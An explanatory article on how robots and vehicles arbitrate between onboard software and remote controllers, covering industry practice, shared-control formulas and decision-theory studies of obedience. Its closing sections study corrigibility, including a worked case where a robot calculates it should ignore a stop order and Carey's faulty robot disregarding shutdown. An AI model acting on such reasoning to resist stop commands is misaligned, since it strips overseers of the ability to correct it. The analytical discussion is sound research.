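# When a robot's onboard model and its remote controller disagree, which should prevail

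## Machines controlled partly on board and partly from afar

In many robots, drones and road vehicles, onboard software turns sensor readings into movement while a person or computer elsewhere sends instructions over a network. A driverless taxi steers and brakes by itself, but its software can send a question to a remote worker when a row of traffic cones is ambiguous. A warehouse robot drives itself along an aisle that a central computer picked. The two sources of control usually agree. When they don't, the machine can still carry out only one action, and the rule or program that selects it is called arbitration.

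*Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (Brettin, Braun and colleagues, 2025) divides a remotely operated system into three parts: the robot, the communication link and the operator's interface. The robot needs sensors good enough for a distant person to follow the scene, a way for commands to reach the steering, brakes or motors, and a radio. A robot that can also act without help has a further part, the onboard model, which is the software that turns its sensor readings into actions. The remote side is whatever sends instructions over the link.

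Two control loops run at once. In the shorter loop, the onboard model turns sensor readings into movement many times a second. The longer loop sends video and other data across the network to the remote controller, which works out an instruction and sends it back to a machine that may have moved in the meantime. Engineers have less control over the network link than over any other part of the system. Its quality varies with place, network load and time of day, and Brettin and colleagues argue that a safety plan has to assume there will sometimes be a lost link, meaning that usable commands no longer reach the machine.

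### Remote assistance and remote driving

The usual terms for road vehicles come from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the engineering standard that defines the "levels" of driving automation. It defines remote assistance as information or advice that a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle when it meets a situation its automation cannot manage. The vehicle still does all the driving. In one of SAE's examples, a car stops for an object that looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. In another, the car reaches unannounced roadworks and a person sends it a new path around them.

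In remote driving, a distant person does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating in real time. SAE gives that person authority to override the automation's steering and speed.

Most American driverless-vehicle companies say their remote workers only assist the vehicle. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use these workers. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its specialists give information or advice and cannot drive the truck. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox gave similar answers. Tesla said that, as a last resort, its operators can take direct control of a car moving at 2 mph or less and then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo also described a tool that comes close to remote driving. A specially trained agent can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, at a fixed steering angle, to get it off a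 fast road. Waymo said that nobody had used the tool outside training.

SAE's definitions fit current practice only roughly. Waymo's software sends requests not only in "a situation it cannot manage" but also when it could confidently proceed and more context might help. Both definitions also require a human, so a large AI model that sent the car the same path around the same roadworks would not be providing remote assistance in SAE's sense. The wording may change, since ISO has marked the joint edition, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), for revision. But the useful part of the distinction is whether the vehicle keeps driving itself, which doesn't depend on who or what is advising it.

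### A person, a fleet computer or a larger model

Remote help for driverless taxis comes mostly from people, each serving many cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. No agent watches a particular car continuously. Instead, the car's software sends a request, and an available agent with the right certification takes it. Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of these requests before the agent answers.

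In factories and warehouses, the remote controller is often a program. The German automotive association VDA publishes a common, non-binding interface between such programs and their robots, *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026). Under it, fleet control assigns orders, directs traffic, clears deadlocks and sends robots to charge. Each robot works out its own position, follows its route, performs actions such as picking up a load, and keeps reporting its status. *Teleoperating Mobile Robots via VDA 5050*, by Wagner, Toenning and colleagues, describes human remote control as a practical fallback for rare cases that exceed a robot's autonomy, and notes that the VDA interface doesn't natively support it. A robot with human control added has two remote controllers, which can also disagree with each other.

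The third kind of remote controller is a larger AI model. Anthropic's Claude models, working on Earth, used orbital images and terrain-slope data to write waypoints for the Perseverance rover on Mars. The rover drove 210 metres along these waypoints on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December. According to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), engineers ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover before the drives and checked more than 500,000 variables.

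In *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a much tighter coupling for robot arms. They put a model with seven billion parameters in the cloud, because a model that size is hard to fit on a robot with little power or room for weight. The model takes a camera image and a written instruction and returns a set of numbers that encodes the task. A small network on the robot never waits for the cloud, but combines the latest set it has received with the current camera view and outputs the movement.

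### What each side has to go on

The onboard model gets readings from the machine's own cameras, laser scanners and wheel sensors with almost no delay. The remote side gets only what the link carries, though that can be a lot. Waymo's *Fleet response* describes live feeds from the exterior cameras, a three-dimensional rendering of what the car's software has detected, and a rewind function for checking what happened a moment ago. Even so, *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) lists the operator's reduced awareness of the surroundings as a lasting problem, particularly when the operator is steering directly.

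The remote side has a broader view. Under the VDA interface, fleet control holds the full map of routes, including restrictions on which robot may use which stretch. Each robot receives an order made up of permitted stretches, without the restrictions themselves. If the order sends it on a long detour past an aisle that its own scanner shows to be empty, the robot has no onboard information about the reason.

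A remote person can add judgement, such as recognising that a bag is empty. Sometimes the remote side also has authority that the onboard system cannot get from sensor readings. SAE International lists acting as the responsible agent towards police, emergency responders and other authorities as one of a fleet operator's functions, and Waymo has a team in the United States that deals with these authorities.

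### How old a command is when it arrives

Senator Edward J. Markey also asked the companies about delay, and his office published their answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators* in 2026. The distances in the table are speed multiplied by delay. At 35 mph, or 15.6 metres per second, a car covers about 3.9 metres in 250 milliseconds. A dash means his office published no figure.

| Company | Usual one-way delay | Distance at 35 mph | Worst case |
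|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | 2.3 m | – |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms | 3.9 m | – |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 1.6–2.2 m | 500 ms (7.8 m) |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 3.1 m | – |
| Motional, car to agent | 300 ms | 4.7 m | – |
| Motional, agent to car | 80 ms | 1.3 m | – |
| Zoox | – | – | 333 ms (5.2 m) |
| Aurora, Tesla | – | – | – |

These figures are one-way, and a command depends on both directions. If the return leg from Waymo's overseas centres takes as long as the outward one, a car moving at 35 mph travels 7.8 metres between the camera taking the picture and the command arriving, not counting the time the operator takes to decide. Deciding takes longer than transmission. Waymo's letter to Markey put the average time from request to answer at "a matter of seconds", and a car at 35 mph travels 47 metres in three seconds. Often the car is moving more slowly than that.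 Motional wrote that its requests typically come from vehicles that are stationary or moving very slowly.

The senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance. The companies argue that remote assistance tolerates delay because the car checks every suggestion against current conditions. Latency figures can't confirm this, because it depends on how well the onboard software does the checking.

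Mars is the extreme case because a signal takes about twenty minutes to get there, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. At JPL's average distance of 225 million kilometres, it would take twelve and a half minutes, so twenty is towards the long end. Nobody can steer a rover directly with that delay, so planners send a list of waypoints and the rover drives itself between them.

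Peng and colleagues measured how old images affect a robot that relies on them. In simulated handling tasks, an existing model called OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 93 to 99 percent of the time with current images. When the images were up to ten control steps old, its success rate fell to between 4 and 26 percent, depending on the set of tasks. The split system succeeded 64 to 78 percent of the time with images up to forty steps old.

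Two changes account for that. The onboard network has its own current camera view, and the researchers trained the cloud model to produce the same correct movement from both current and outdated images. On one set of tasks, with delays of up to ten steps, the system scored 80.6 percent without the onboard view, 84.6 percent without the training on outdated images, and 94.2 percent with both. Results from a real arm were consistent with this, though the sample was small. The arm succeeded in eight of ten attempts on stationary tasks and seven of ten on moving ones after the team added a full second of network delay.

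### Why the two sides disagree

A robot and its remote controller sometimes have different information. For example, fleet control may send a robot down an aisle that the controller's map shows as clear, while the robot's scanner detects a pallet that fell there a minute ago.

The onboard model and the remote controller can also agree about the situation but follow different goals or rules. For example, a delivery drone's software may keep it at least ten metres from any building, while a dispatcher orders it to fly within three metres of one to leave a parcel on a balcony.

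The onboard software and the remote assistant can also disagree because one of them is wrong. For example, the assistant might mistake a parked lorry for one waiting at a traffic light and tell a taxi to queue behind it, even though the taxi's software has correctly classified the lorry as parked. The software could just as easily misclassify the lorry.

A late message produces a disagreement that didn't exist when it was sent. Suppose a remote assistant approves a left turn across an empty road, but the approval takes four seconds to arrive, and by then a cyclist is in the way. This is a stale command, one that is genuine but arrives too late to fit the situation it was given for.

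Finally, the message may be forged. For example, someone in a car park might transmit an order telling a security robot to return to its charger, using the same format as its control room. This is a spoofed command, which is different from a command sent by an attacker who has taken over the control room's real account.

It can be hard for a machine to tell why a remote command conflicts with its own sensors. Suppose a car receives "proceed" while its camera shows something in the way. The remote assistant may have recognised an empty bag, misjudged a solid box, or answered before the box fell off a van, or the message may not have come from an assistant at all. The command is the same in every case, but some causes can be detected from other evidence, such as a timestamp or a missing credential. May Mobility told Markey that its system blocks expired and unauthorised commands. Such checks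 don't catch an honest mistake by an authorised assistant if the command arrives on time.

### What the remote side can order

Commands differ in how much control they take from the onboard model. They fall roughly into four types: stop, proceed, follow this path, and change the goal. For each type, a designer has to decide whether the machine may block the command (a veto), replace it with its own action (an override), or blend the command with its own action.

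Remote stop commands can differ in when and how they stop a machine. In the VDA interface, a pause command ends automatic driving without waiting for the robot to reach the next point on its route, whereas a robot whose order is cancelled may continue to that point. For road vehicles, the remote side may be able to trigger emergency braking or a manoeuvre that ends in a minimal risk condition, SAE's term for the stable stopped state of a vehicle that cannot or should not continue its trip.

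An instruction to proceed removes a machine's hesitation, but it need not be an explicit order to move. In one scheme that Majstorović and colleagues describe, the operator draws a polygon around an object on the screen, and the vehicle's software reclassifies that area as free space. If this clears the path, the car drives on. The VDA command that ends a pause can even restart a robot that somebody stopped with a button on the machine itself, if the site has configured it that way.

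Path commands vary the most in how much the operator decides. With the least operator input, the vehicle computes several routes and the operator picks one. With waypoint guidance, the operator clicks points on a map or camera image, and the vehicle plans its exact track through or near them, adjusting for what its sensors detect. With trajectory guidance, the operator supplies both the path and the speeds, and the vehicle follows them. Researchers disagree on how trajectory guidance fits SAE's categories. Majstorović and colleagues class it as remote driving, whereas *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a comparison of ways to guide automated vehicles through roadworks, treats it as remote assistance.

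A change of goal is a new destination, a new task or the end of a trip. Tesla's letter lists changes of destination among the commands its operators can send. SAE International counts revised goals and tasks as remote assistance, but it treats the choice of destination as dispatching, which is not part of the driving task. The onboard model often has no competing estimate, because its sensor readings have no bearing on whether a passenger should go to the airport or the station. Delay also matters less, because a destination received four seconds late is usually still right, unlike a path through traffic.

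## Ways of dividing authority

Engineers have five main ways to settle a disagreement between the onboard model and the remote controller. To compare them, suppose a delivery robot is standing on a pavement, and four metres ahead is an object that could be a solid box or an empty bag. The remote operator orders the robot to proceed at 2 metres per second, but the onboard model would keep it still.

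| Scheme | Rule | If it is a box | If it is a bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote override | A remote command replaces the onboard model's action | Robot hits it at 2 m/s | Robot drives on |
| Advice the machine may reject | Robot follows the command only if its own safety check passes | Robot stays still | Robot stays still, unless the operator's answer changes the check |
| Command inside a safety envelope | Robot carries out the command up to limits that it enforces itself | Robot stops short, if the limits cover distance to objects | Same as for the box |
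| Linear blending | Robot carries out a weighted average of the two actions | Robot hits it more slowly | Robot drives on slowly |
| Exclusive switching | One side has full control until a handover | Depends on who has control | Depends on who has control |

None of these rules gives the right result in both columns every time, because deciding which side prevails doesn't identify the object.

### Override and switching

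Remote override works command by command, while exclusive switching gives one side control for a stretch of time, and the other side's choices have no effect until a handover. If only the onboard model can trigger the handover, an operator who notices a child behind the robot can't take over to stop it. If only the operator can, a robot under remote control can't take control back when its scanner detects the box.

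*MOSAIC* (Oberacker, Richter et al., 2026) describes a team of five exploration robots supervised by one operator, who switches between three levels. At the mission level, the robots choose their own objectives. At the task level, the operator can send a robot to a particular position, and the robot works out the route. At the driver level, the operator's input determines the robot's motion, and the robot pursues no task of its own. Protective functions, such as one that keeps the robot from walking into an obstacle, can stay on at the driver level, but they can only restrict the operator's commands and never start a movement. This level therefore combines switching with a safety envelope.

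Without that protection, a handover can be dangerous. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) gives the example of a driver who looks up from a phone, wrongly concludes that the car is heading for a crash, and jerks the wheel. The software had the car under control, but with exclusive switching, grabbing the wheel gives the driver complete authority. A remote operator can be in a similar position. Tener and Lanir point out in *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) that operators usually join a session without knowing what led up to it.

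### What the companies told the Senate

In their 2026 letters to Senator Markey, every company except Tesla said that its onboard software can reject a remote worker's suggestions. Waymo describes its agents' input as advice that the software can "use or reject". Aurora wrote that its trucks act on a suggestion "only if and when" they can find a safe way to do so. Zoox said its cars keep final control over their path and would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality. May Mobility's software can also adjust or delay a suggestion. Waymo described a car that waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it.

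Motional's letter comes closest to addressing the conflict in the table. According to the letter, the car will not proceed if its software detects an object in the planned path, whatever the remote agent suggests. Read literally, that rule leaves a car stuck behind an empty bag, the example SAE International uses to explain what remote assistance is for. If the doubt that made the car ask for help also makes it reject the agent's suggestions, the agent cannot get it moving, and Motional may have to send someone to the car.

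The advice is therefore useful only if it changes something in the safety check. The operator might mark the area as free space, as in the scheme Majstorović and colleagues describe, so that the check runs on a corrected picture of the road. Or the operator might relax a driving rule while the collision check stays the same. In a similar arrangement, May Mobility's agents can approve a manoeuvre outside the vehicle's pre-approved driving behaviour, but the software still has to validate it.

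The letters describe how the companies designed their systems but include little about how often the software rejects advice. Markey asked what share of sessions ended with human input changing the vehicle's plan. Waymo and May Mobility declined to answer, calling the figure confidential. Waymo did say that before each release it tests its software's ability to refuse unsafe paths.

Tesla described a different arrangement, in which operators can nudge the car a short distance forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla says all remote actions take place inside a safety envelope. The car limits speed and acceleration, and it checks the connection and its own systems before accepting a command. Tesla's letter is inconsistent about when remote driving can begin, requiring a speed of 2 mph or less in one place and a stationary car in another.

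None of the limits Tesla lists concerns the distance to an object. According to the letter, the car may restrict some functions depending on its situation, so it may also check for collisions. With only a speed limit, an operator could still drive the car into the box, but the crash would be much milder than at normal speed because a car has about a twelfth as much kinetic energy at 10 mph as at 35 mph.

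Waymo's tool for getting a stopped car off a fast road falls between these designs. The car creeps at a fixed speed and steering angle, so the onboard software has little to plan. Waymo says in general that its software can refuse unsafe guidance, but its description of this tool doesn't mention refusal. Refusing may be riskier than complying here, because it could leave the car stopped in a fast lane.

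### Why an average can hit the obstacle

Linear blending gives each side's command a weight and adds the results:

u = (1 − α)·u_human + α·u_robot

Here u_human and u_robot are the two commands, for example velocities, and u is the command the robot carries out. The weight α ranges from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the robot does. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) notes that exclusive switching is a special case of blending in which α is always 0 or 1.

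*Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) used this formula to help people move a robot arm with a joystick. The arm's software guesses which object the person is reaching for. Its confidence, and with it α, rises when the joystick points towards that object and when the gripper gets close to it. The researchers capped α at 0.8 so that the person always has some control. In a study with 18 users, moving the arm with this help took much less effort than moving it without.

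A formula that works well for reaching can fail when one side commands a stop. In the delivery robot's case, u_human is 2 metres per second and u_robot is zero. With α at the cap, the result is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0, or 0.4 metres per second, so the robot still reaches the box, after ten seconds instead of two. The confidence score doesn't help, because it measures how well the software has predicted what the person wants, not whether the path is clear. Belsare and colleagues' study was about picking up objects with an arm that moved at 5 centimetres per second, so this is not a criticism of it.

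Averaging can also cause a collision when both commands are safe. Suppose the operator orders the robot to pass the box 2 metres to the left of its centre, while the onboard model plans to pass 2 metres to the right. The robot needs at least 1.5 metres on either side to clear the box. Counting right as positive, the blended position is:

(1 − α)·(−2) + α·2 = 4α − 2

At α = 0.5 the sideways offset is zero, and the robot drives into the middle of the box. It hits the box at any α between 0.125 and 0.875. With α capped at 0.8, it can move at most 1.2 metres to the right, which isn't enough to clear the box. The cap is meant to protect the operator's influence, but in this example it also stops the robot from taking its own safe route while the operator keeps ordering it left.

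Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, set out the general problem with blending the two sides' commands. When the two sides choose different safe routes around an obstacle, nearly equal weights give an unsafe path. Very unequal weights avoid the collision, but only by letting one side decide the route. The problem arises because the set of safe positions is nonconvex, meaning that a straight line between two safe points can pass through unsafe ones.

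The robot can also choose between the commands at random. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols* does this because commands such as "up" and "right" can't be meaningfully averaged. The blend then sets the probability of each command. In the left-or-right case, the robot would go left with probability 1 − α and right with probability α, and either would be safe as long as it didn't choose again halfway round. But if the operator orders it to go straight at a box, it still obeys with probability 1 − α.

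Trautman's own solution is for the onboard software to keep several safe routes in mind instead of only its favourite. It then scores each route for safety and efficiency, and multiplies the score by a measure of agreement with the operator:

exp(−(h − f)² / 2γ)

In this expression, h is the operator's path, f is the robot's, and a smaller γ ties the robot's path more closely to the operator's. If the software rates a route on the right slightly higher but also has a safe route on the left, the robot goes left when the operator orders it to. This seems better than averaging the two paths, because the operator's preference decides between routes that are all safe. However, the paper reports no experiments, and the method relies on the onboard software to recognise safe routes.

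Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, kept the average and put a safety envelope after it. Their system is for robot arms. It calculates h, which is now the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a safety margin, and limits how much of that distance the arm can use up in one step. In simplified form, the rule is:

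change in h ≥ −γh

With γ = 0.1 and 10 centimetres to spare, the arm can get at most 1 centimetre closer in the next step, and with nothing to spare it can't get any closer. The software looks for the arm position that best follows the blended command without breaking this rule.

The order of the two stages matters because of how the team sets α. The robot's weight falls as its proposal and the person's get further apart, so the person has more influence the more they disagree. That makes sense if the robot has misunderstood the person's goal, but if the person hasn't seen an obstacle, it makes a collision more likely, and the filter has to prevent it. In simulations and a virtual-reality study with ten people, the filter reduced the time the arm spent too close to obstacles without making the arm worse at its task. Guler and colleagues acknowledge that their solver enforces the limit only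 approximately.

A filter like this can also stop a machine that should move. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* describes a driver trying to merge into heavy traffic in a car with blended control and a guard that blocks unsafe commands. The software can't find a route it rates as safe enough, so it overrides the driver every time and the car doesn't move. Without the guard, the car can merge but may crash.

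### Logical and physical constraints

Tener and Lanir suggest dividing authority by what is stopping the car. They think the operator should be able to override a logical constraint, such as a shadow or a continuous lane line that the car has to cross to get round an animal, but not a physical obstacle, such as a wall or a deep puddle. They designed a touch-screen interface for giving cars commands such as "bypass from left" and tested a prototype with 14 people who had experience with remotely operated vehicles.

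The lane line fits this rule well. The car and the operator agree about where the line is, and the operator has a good reason to allow the car to cross it. The onboard software can still check for oncoming traffic as the car crosses. The shadow is a harder case because the software detects it as an object in the road, just as it would a wall. If the software had identified it as a shadow, the operator would have nothing to override.

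Tener and Lanir also describe a case that tests their proposal. A car detects something moving ahead but can't tell whether it is a falling rock or a flying plastic bag, so the operator selects the object on the screen and labels it. If the car's classification decides which rule applies, the car has to treat the unknown object as physical, and the operator can't help. If the operator's label decides, calling the object a bag is enough to remove the protection, and an operator who mistakes a rock for a bag can send the car into it. The distinction only works once somebody has correctly identified the object, which is what the car and the operator disagree about here.

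I think the proposal needs a third category for objects that the car can't identify. For these, the operator's label could count as evidence but not be decisive. If the laser scanner shows a large, solid surface across the whole lane, the car should refuse to proceed, however confident the operator is. If the sensor readings fit either a bag or a rock, the car could accept the label and move slowly enough to stop if better readings show a rock. Waymo's agents take seconds to answer, so the onboard software has to brake or swerve by itself while a rock is still falling. The operator's label is useful only once the car has stopped.

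The permission also needs a limit, because otherwise the car could move farther than the operator meant to approve. Five participants wanted Tener and Lanir to refine the "progress slowly" command, and one asked whether the car would move a fixed distance or do something else.

### When the remote side is a model

Many robot systems use the same split as Peng and colleagues, between a large, slow model and a small, fast one, often called a policy. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a pattern in which the slow model sends the policy a subgoal, such as "pick up the plate", and updates it from time to time. In *Robostral Navigate* (2026), for instance, an 8-billion-parameter model chooses a waypoint every two seconds, and a 121-million-parameter model plans a path towards it ten times a second.

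Systems that pair a slow model with a fast one don't always put the slow one in the cloud and the fast one on the robot. In the real-world tests in *Ground Slow, Move Fast* (2025), both ran on a remote server, and the robot sent images and received a trajectory to follow. A robot built that way loses both models when the link fails, even though its design seems to separate thinking from reflexes.

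Other systems do put part of the control on the robot:

- *Gemini Robotics* (2025) has its main model in the cloud, which responds in under 160 milliseconds. A smaller decoder on the robot's own computer turns the result into movements. The whole process takes about 250 milliseconds.
- *Embodied Navigation Foundation Model* (2025) sends a trajectory over the internet from a remote server. Each robot's local planner then converts it into commands for the motors, using a laser scanner if necessary.
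- *ReVNM* (2026) runs its model on a computer attached to a fixed camera that watches the whole area. The robot has no camera. It receives waypoints and uses a simple laser scanner and its own motion planning to follow them.

A local planner with a laser scanner can in principle stop for a box regardless of the cloud model's output. This override is narrow, because the planner can't judge whether the trip makes sense. The ReVNM robot also can't tell a bag from a box, so relying on the remote camera for that is reasonable.

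Learned policies may have no way to reject a subgoal. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) describes the standard design, in which the fast policy samples an action given a subgoal and the current observation. The policy always produces some action, so a bad subgoal just leads to a different movement unless the policy has learned to hold still when the subgoal is bad.

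*VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) tested two versions of the robot model GR00T on instructions that were impossible in the scene. The robots held still in none of 400 episodes, and the two versions completed some other task that the scene allowed in 61 and 73 percent of episodes. Checking only that an instruction is present doesn't solve this, since everything a cloud planner sends would pass. The paper concludes that the guarantee that a robot will hold still when given an impossible instruction has to come from outside the policy.

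*HazardArena* (2026) adds such a check as a wrapper around the policy. A separate judge either allows the policy's action or replaces it with a command to hold still. To save time, the system runs the judge only at the start of the task and then about every 20 control steps. It applies the latest result just before the robot commits to an action, because stopping later can leave the robot physically unstable. If the judge ran in the cloud alongside a remote controller, a robot that lost its connection would lose both its instructions and its ability to refuse an action.

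*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) divides authority between a large model and the robot's executor, the program that carries out the plan. The model chooses the strategy, decides the order of reversible exploration and diagnoses failed actions. Only the executor can start an irreversible action, and it controls the sensing that must come first. If there is no safe way to continue, it pauses. This division is promising because the executor doesn't have to reason better than the model. It only has to identify the actions it can't undo and the checks they require.

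Whether a robot should defer to a cloud model as it would to a person depends on the reason for deferring. If the reason is a better view, as when the ReVNM camera can see round a corner, the robot has as much reason to defer to a cloud model as to a person. A cloud model can also answer much faster than a person, although its answer may still be based on an outdated image.

Better judgement is a reason to defer to a cloud model only if tests show that the model has it. Even then, the cloud model's agreement with the onboard model may be weaker evidence than a person's. If both models learned from similar data and receive the same image, they may mistake the same box for a bag, while a person would probably make different mistakes. When one of Waymo's human agents makes a mistake, the company decertifies that agent until they have retrained, but a fault in a cloud model can affect every robot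 that uses it at the same time.

A cloud model that takes over a human operator's job doesn't automatically gain the right to choose the robot's goal. A customer can decide where a parcel goes because it is their parcel. A cloud model that accurately passes on the customer's instruction has the customer's authority for that instruction, but not for steps it adds, such as a short cut across a neighbour's garden. Somebody also still needs to be able to stop both models, partly because a person can catch errors that the software misses.

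## When a machine should obey: the arguments from decision theory

Decision theory treats a remote instruction as evidence. A machine should follow an order it wouldn't have chosen if doing so gives better results on average. That depends on how often each side is wrong, how much harm each kind of mistake does, and how long the controller takes to respond. The best-known model of this choice is a simple game about an off switch. Much of the later work drops one of the game's assumptions and checks whether the machine still has a reason to defer.

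### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is considering one action and has three options. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth some amount U to the human, and switching off is worth zero.

The argument needs five premises:

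1. The robot's only aim is to get the human the highest possible value.
2. The robot doesn't know U, which could be positive or negative.
3. The human knows U and is rational, so the human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative.
4. Waiting costs nothing.
5. The robot has no other way to learn about U.

Acting is worth E[U], the average of U over everything the robot considers possible. Waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], because the human allows good actions and blocks bad ones, which makes their value zero. This can't be lower than E[U] or zero, since max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and zero in every case. So a robot that accepts the premises never has a reason to disable its off switch, even if it is nearly certain that the action is good.

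In the earlier example, the delivery robot has an object ahead that could be a bag or a box. Suppose driving on is worth +10 if the object is a bag, which has a probability of 0.8, and −30 if it is a box.

Acting: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

Deferring to a perfect operator: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The operator's answer is worth 6 points, which is exactly the average loss from hitting boxes.

### Mistakes and delay

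Now suppose the operator gives the wrong answer at rate e, whatever the object is. Deferring is then worth:

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 30 × e = 8 − 14e

Deferring beats acting as long as e is below 3/7, or about 43 percent. The limit is this high because one kind of mistake is worse than the other. An operator who is wrong 30 percent of the time is less accurate than a robot that always assumes the object is a bag, which is wrong only 20 percent of the time. But deferring to that operator is still worth 3.8, against 2 for acting, because most of the operator's mistakes just leave the robot waiting behind a bag.

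Delay changes the result much more. If waiting for an answer subtracts 5 points, deferring is worth 3 − 14e and the limit on e falls to 1/14, or about 7 percent. If it subtracts 6 or more, even a perfect operator isn't worth waiting for.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a different model of human error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The probability that the human allows the action is:

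1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

A larger β means a more erratic human. With β = 10, the operator wrongly stops the robot for 27 percent of bags but lets it hit only 5 percent of boxes, and deferring is worth about 5.6. This seems optimistic for remote operation, because people take extra care only when they can see that the stakes are high, and an operator whose video doesn't show a child has no reason to. The basic trade-off doesn't depend on this formula. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solved the game for any pattern of human error and any robot beliefs, and showed that the robot's best move depends on just five statistics.

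Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the extreme example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because its task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor.

The fifth premise often fails for robots, because they can look again. *The Veto Variable* (2026) stresses that a machine with another source of the same information may prefer to disable its switch and learn more before deciding. Suppose the delivery robot can move a metre closer and rescan the object with a 5 percent error rate, for a penalty of 1 point. Rescanning is worth 8 − 0.7 − 1 = 6.3, while asking the slow operator is worth at most 3.

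A robot can recheck a situation without disabling its off switch. The off-switch game treats acting without permission and disabling the switch as the same move, since both bypass the human, but on a real vehicle they are separate. A driverless taxi can pull away without asking anyone while its remote stop command still works, so a calculation that favours acting without permission isn't an argument for removing the stop command.

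### Gains from disobeying

The off-switch game covers only a human veto. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies orders in general. In the paper's model, a person orders an action at each step, and the robot can carry it out or do something else. The robot infers the person's preferences from the orders so far. If its model of the person is right, the best robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys. It does better when the person makes mistakes, but only by sometimes disobeying. The eventual gain is larger when the person is more erratic, but the robot takes longer to learn enough to achieve it.

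The same reasoning applies to a single order. Suppose the operator is wrong 10 percent of the time, independently of the robot's own errors. The robot can then use Bayes' rule to combine the order with its own estimate:

| Robot's own chance of a box | Order | Chance of a box after the order | Value of driving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Proceed | 3% | +8.9 |
| 20% | Stop | 69% | −17.7 |
| 95% | Proceed | 68% | −17.1 |
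| 1% | Stop | 8% | +6.7 |

In the first two rows, the robot should obey. In the third, it should refuse to drive on, because its scanner evidence outweighs the operator's word. In the last row, the calculation implies that the robot should ignore an order to stop, which is much harder to accept.

Milli and colleagues are cautious about such results because the robot's model of the person may be wrong. They simulated a robot choosing among ten actions for a person who cared about ten features of each action. When the robot's model had extra, irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed. It obeyed too little when the model lacked features that mattered, and could then do worse than if it had always obeyed.

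The warehouse robot that fleet control sends on a detour around an empty aisle could easily have this problem. If its model scores routes only on time and battery use, and the detour takes more of both, no weighting of the two makes the detour the best route. The robot then concludes that fleet control has made a mistake, rather than inferring that the aisle is restricted.

Milli and colleagues suggest a test for whether a robot's model is missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether its model can make sense of each one taken separately. If the model fails too often, the robot goes on obeying. In the simulations, a robot with this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were. The test can only detect missing features that affect those early orders, so ten orders given on ordinary days won't reveal that the model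 has no concept of a police cordon.

How a robot learns a person's preferences also affects whether it obeys. A robot that picks the preferences that best explain its orders is at least as likely to follow the first order as any other robot of this type. Unlike the theoretically optimal robot, it also acts the same way if its designers misjudge how error-prone the person is. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

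### Faults in the machine's own reasoning

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed how a programming error can remove a robot's reason to obey. In the example, the robot's software has a 10 percent chance of a sign error that makes it count a loss as a gain. One available action is worth 2 to the human in half of all cases and −50 in the other half. The faulty software scores these outcomes as +2 and +54, so the robot takes the action whatever the human orders. The −50 outcome therefore occurs in 5 percent of games, which lowers the average result by 2.5 points. The human can never gain more than 2 points in a game, so the average is negative.

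Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the robot decides whether to follow it, because the faulty software calculates that continuing can only bring gains. When Carey hard-coded the robot to stop on command, the human could get an average of 0.9 points. The sign error remained but no longer affected whether the robot stopped.

Ordinary overconfidence has a similar effect. Suppose the delivery robot calculates a 1 percent chance of a box when the true figure is 20 percent. It then values acting at 9.6 points and would ask the operator only if the operator were wrong less than 3 percent of the time. If the operator is wrong 10 percent of the time, the robot drives on without asking and averages 2 points, when asking would average 6.6. It cannot detect the error from its own calculation.

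*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether this kind of disobedience is desirable, as Milli and colleagues argue, or a flaw, as Carey argues. It can be either, depending on whether the robot's model is accurate, but people most need a stop command when it isn't. *Human Control* (2023) notes that inaccurate starting beliefs can lead this type of machine to ignore instructions that would correct an important error.

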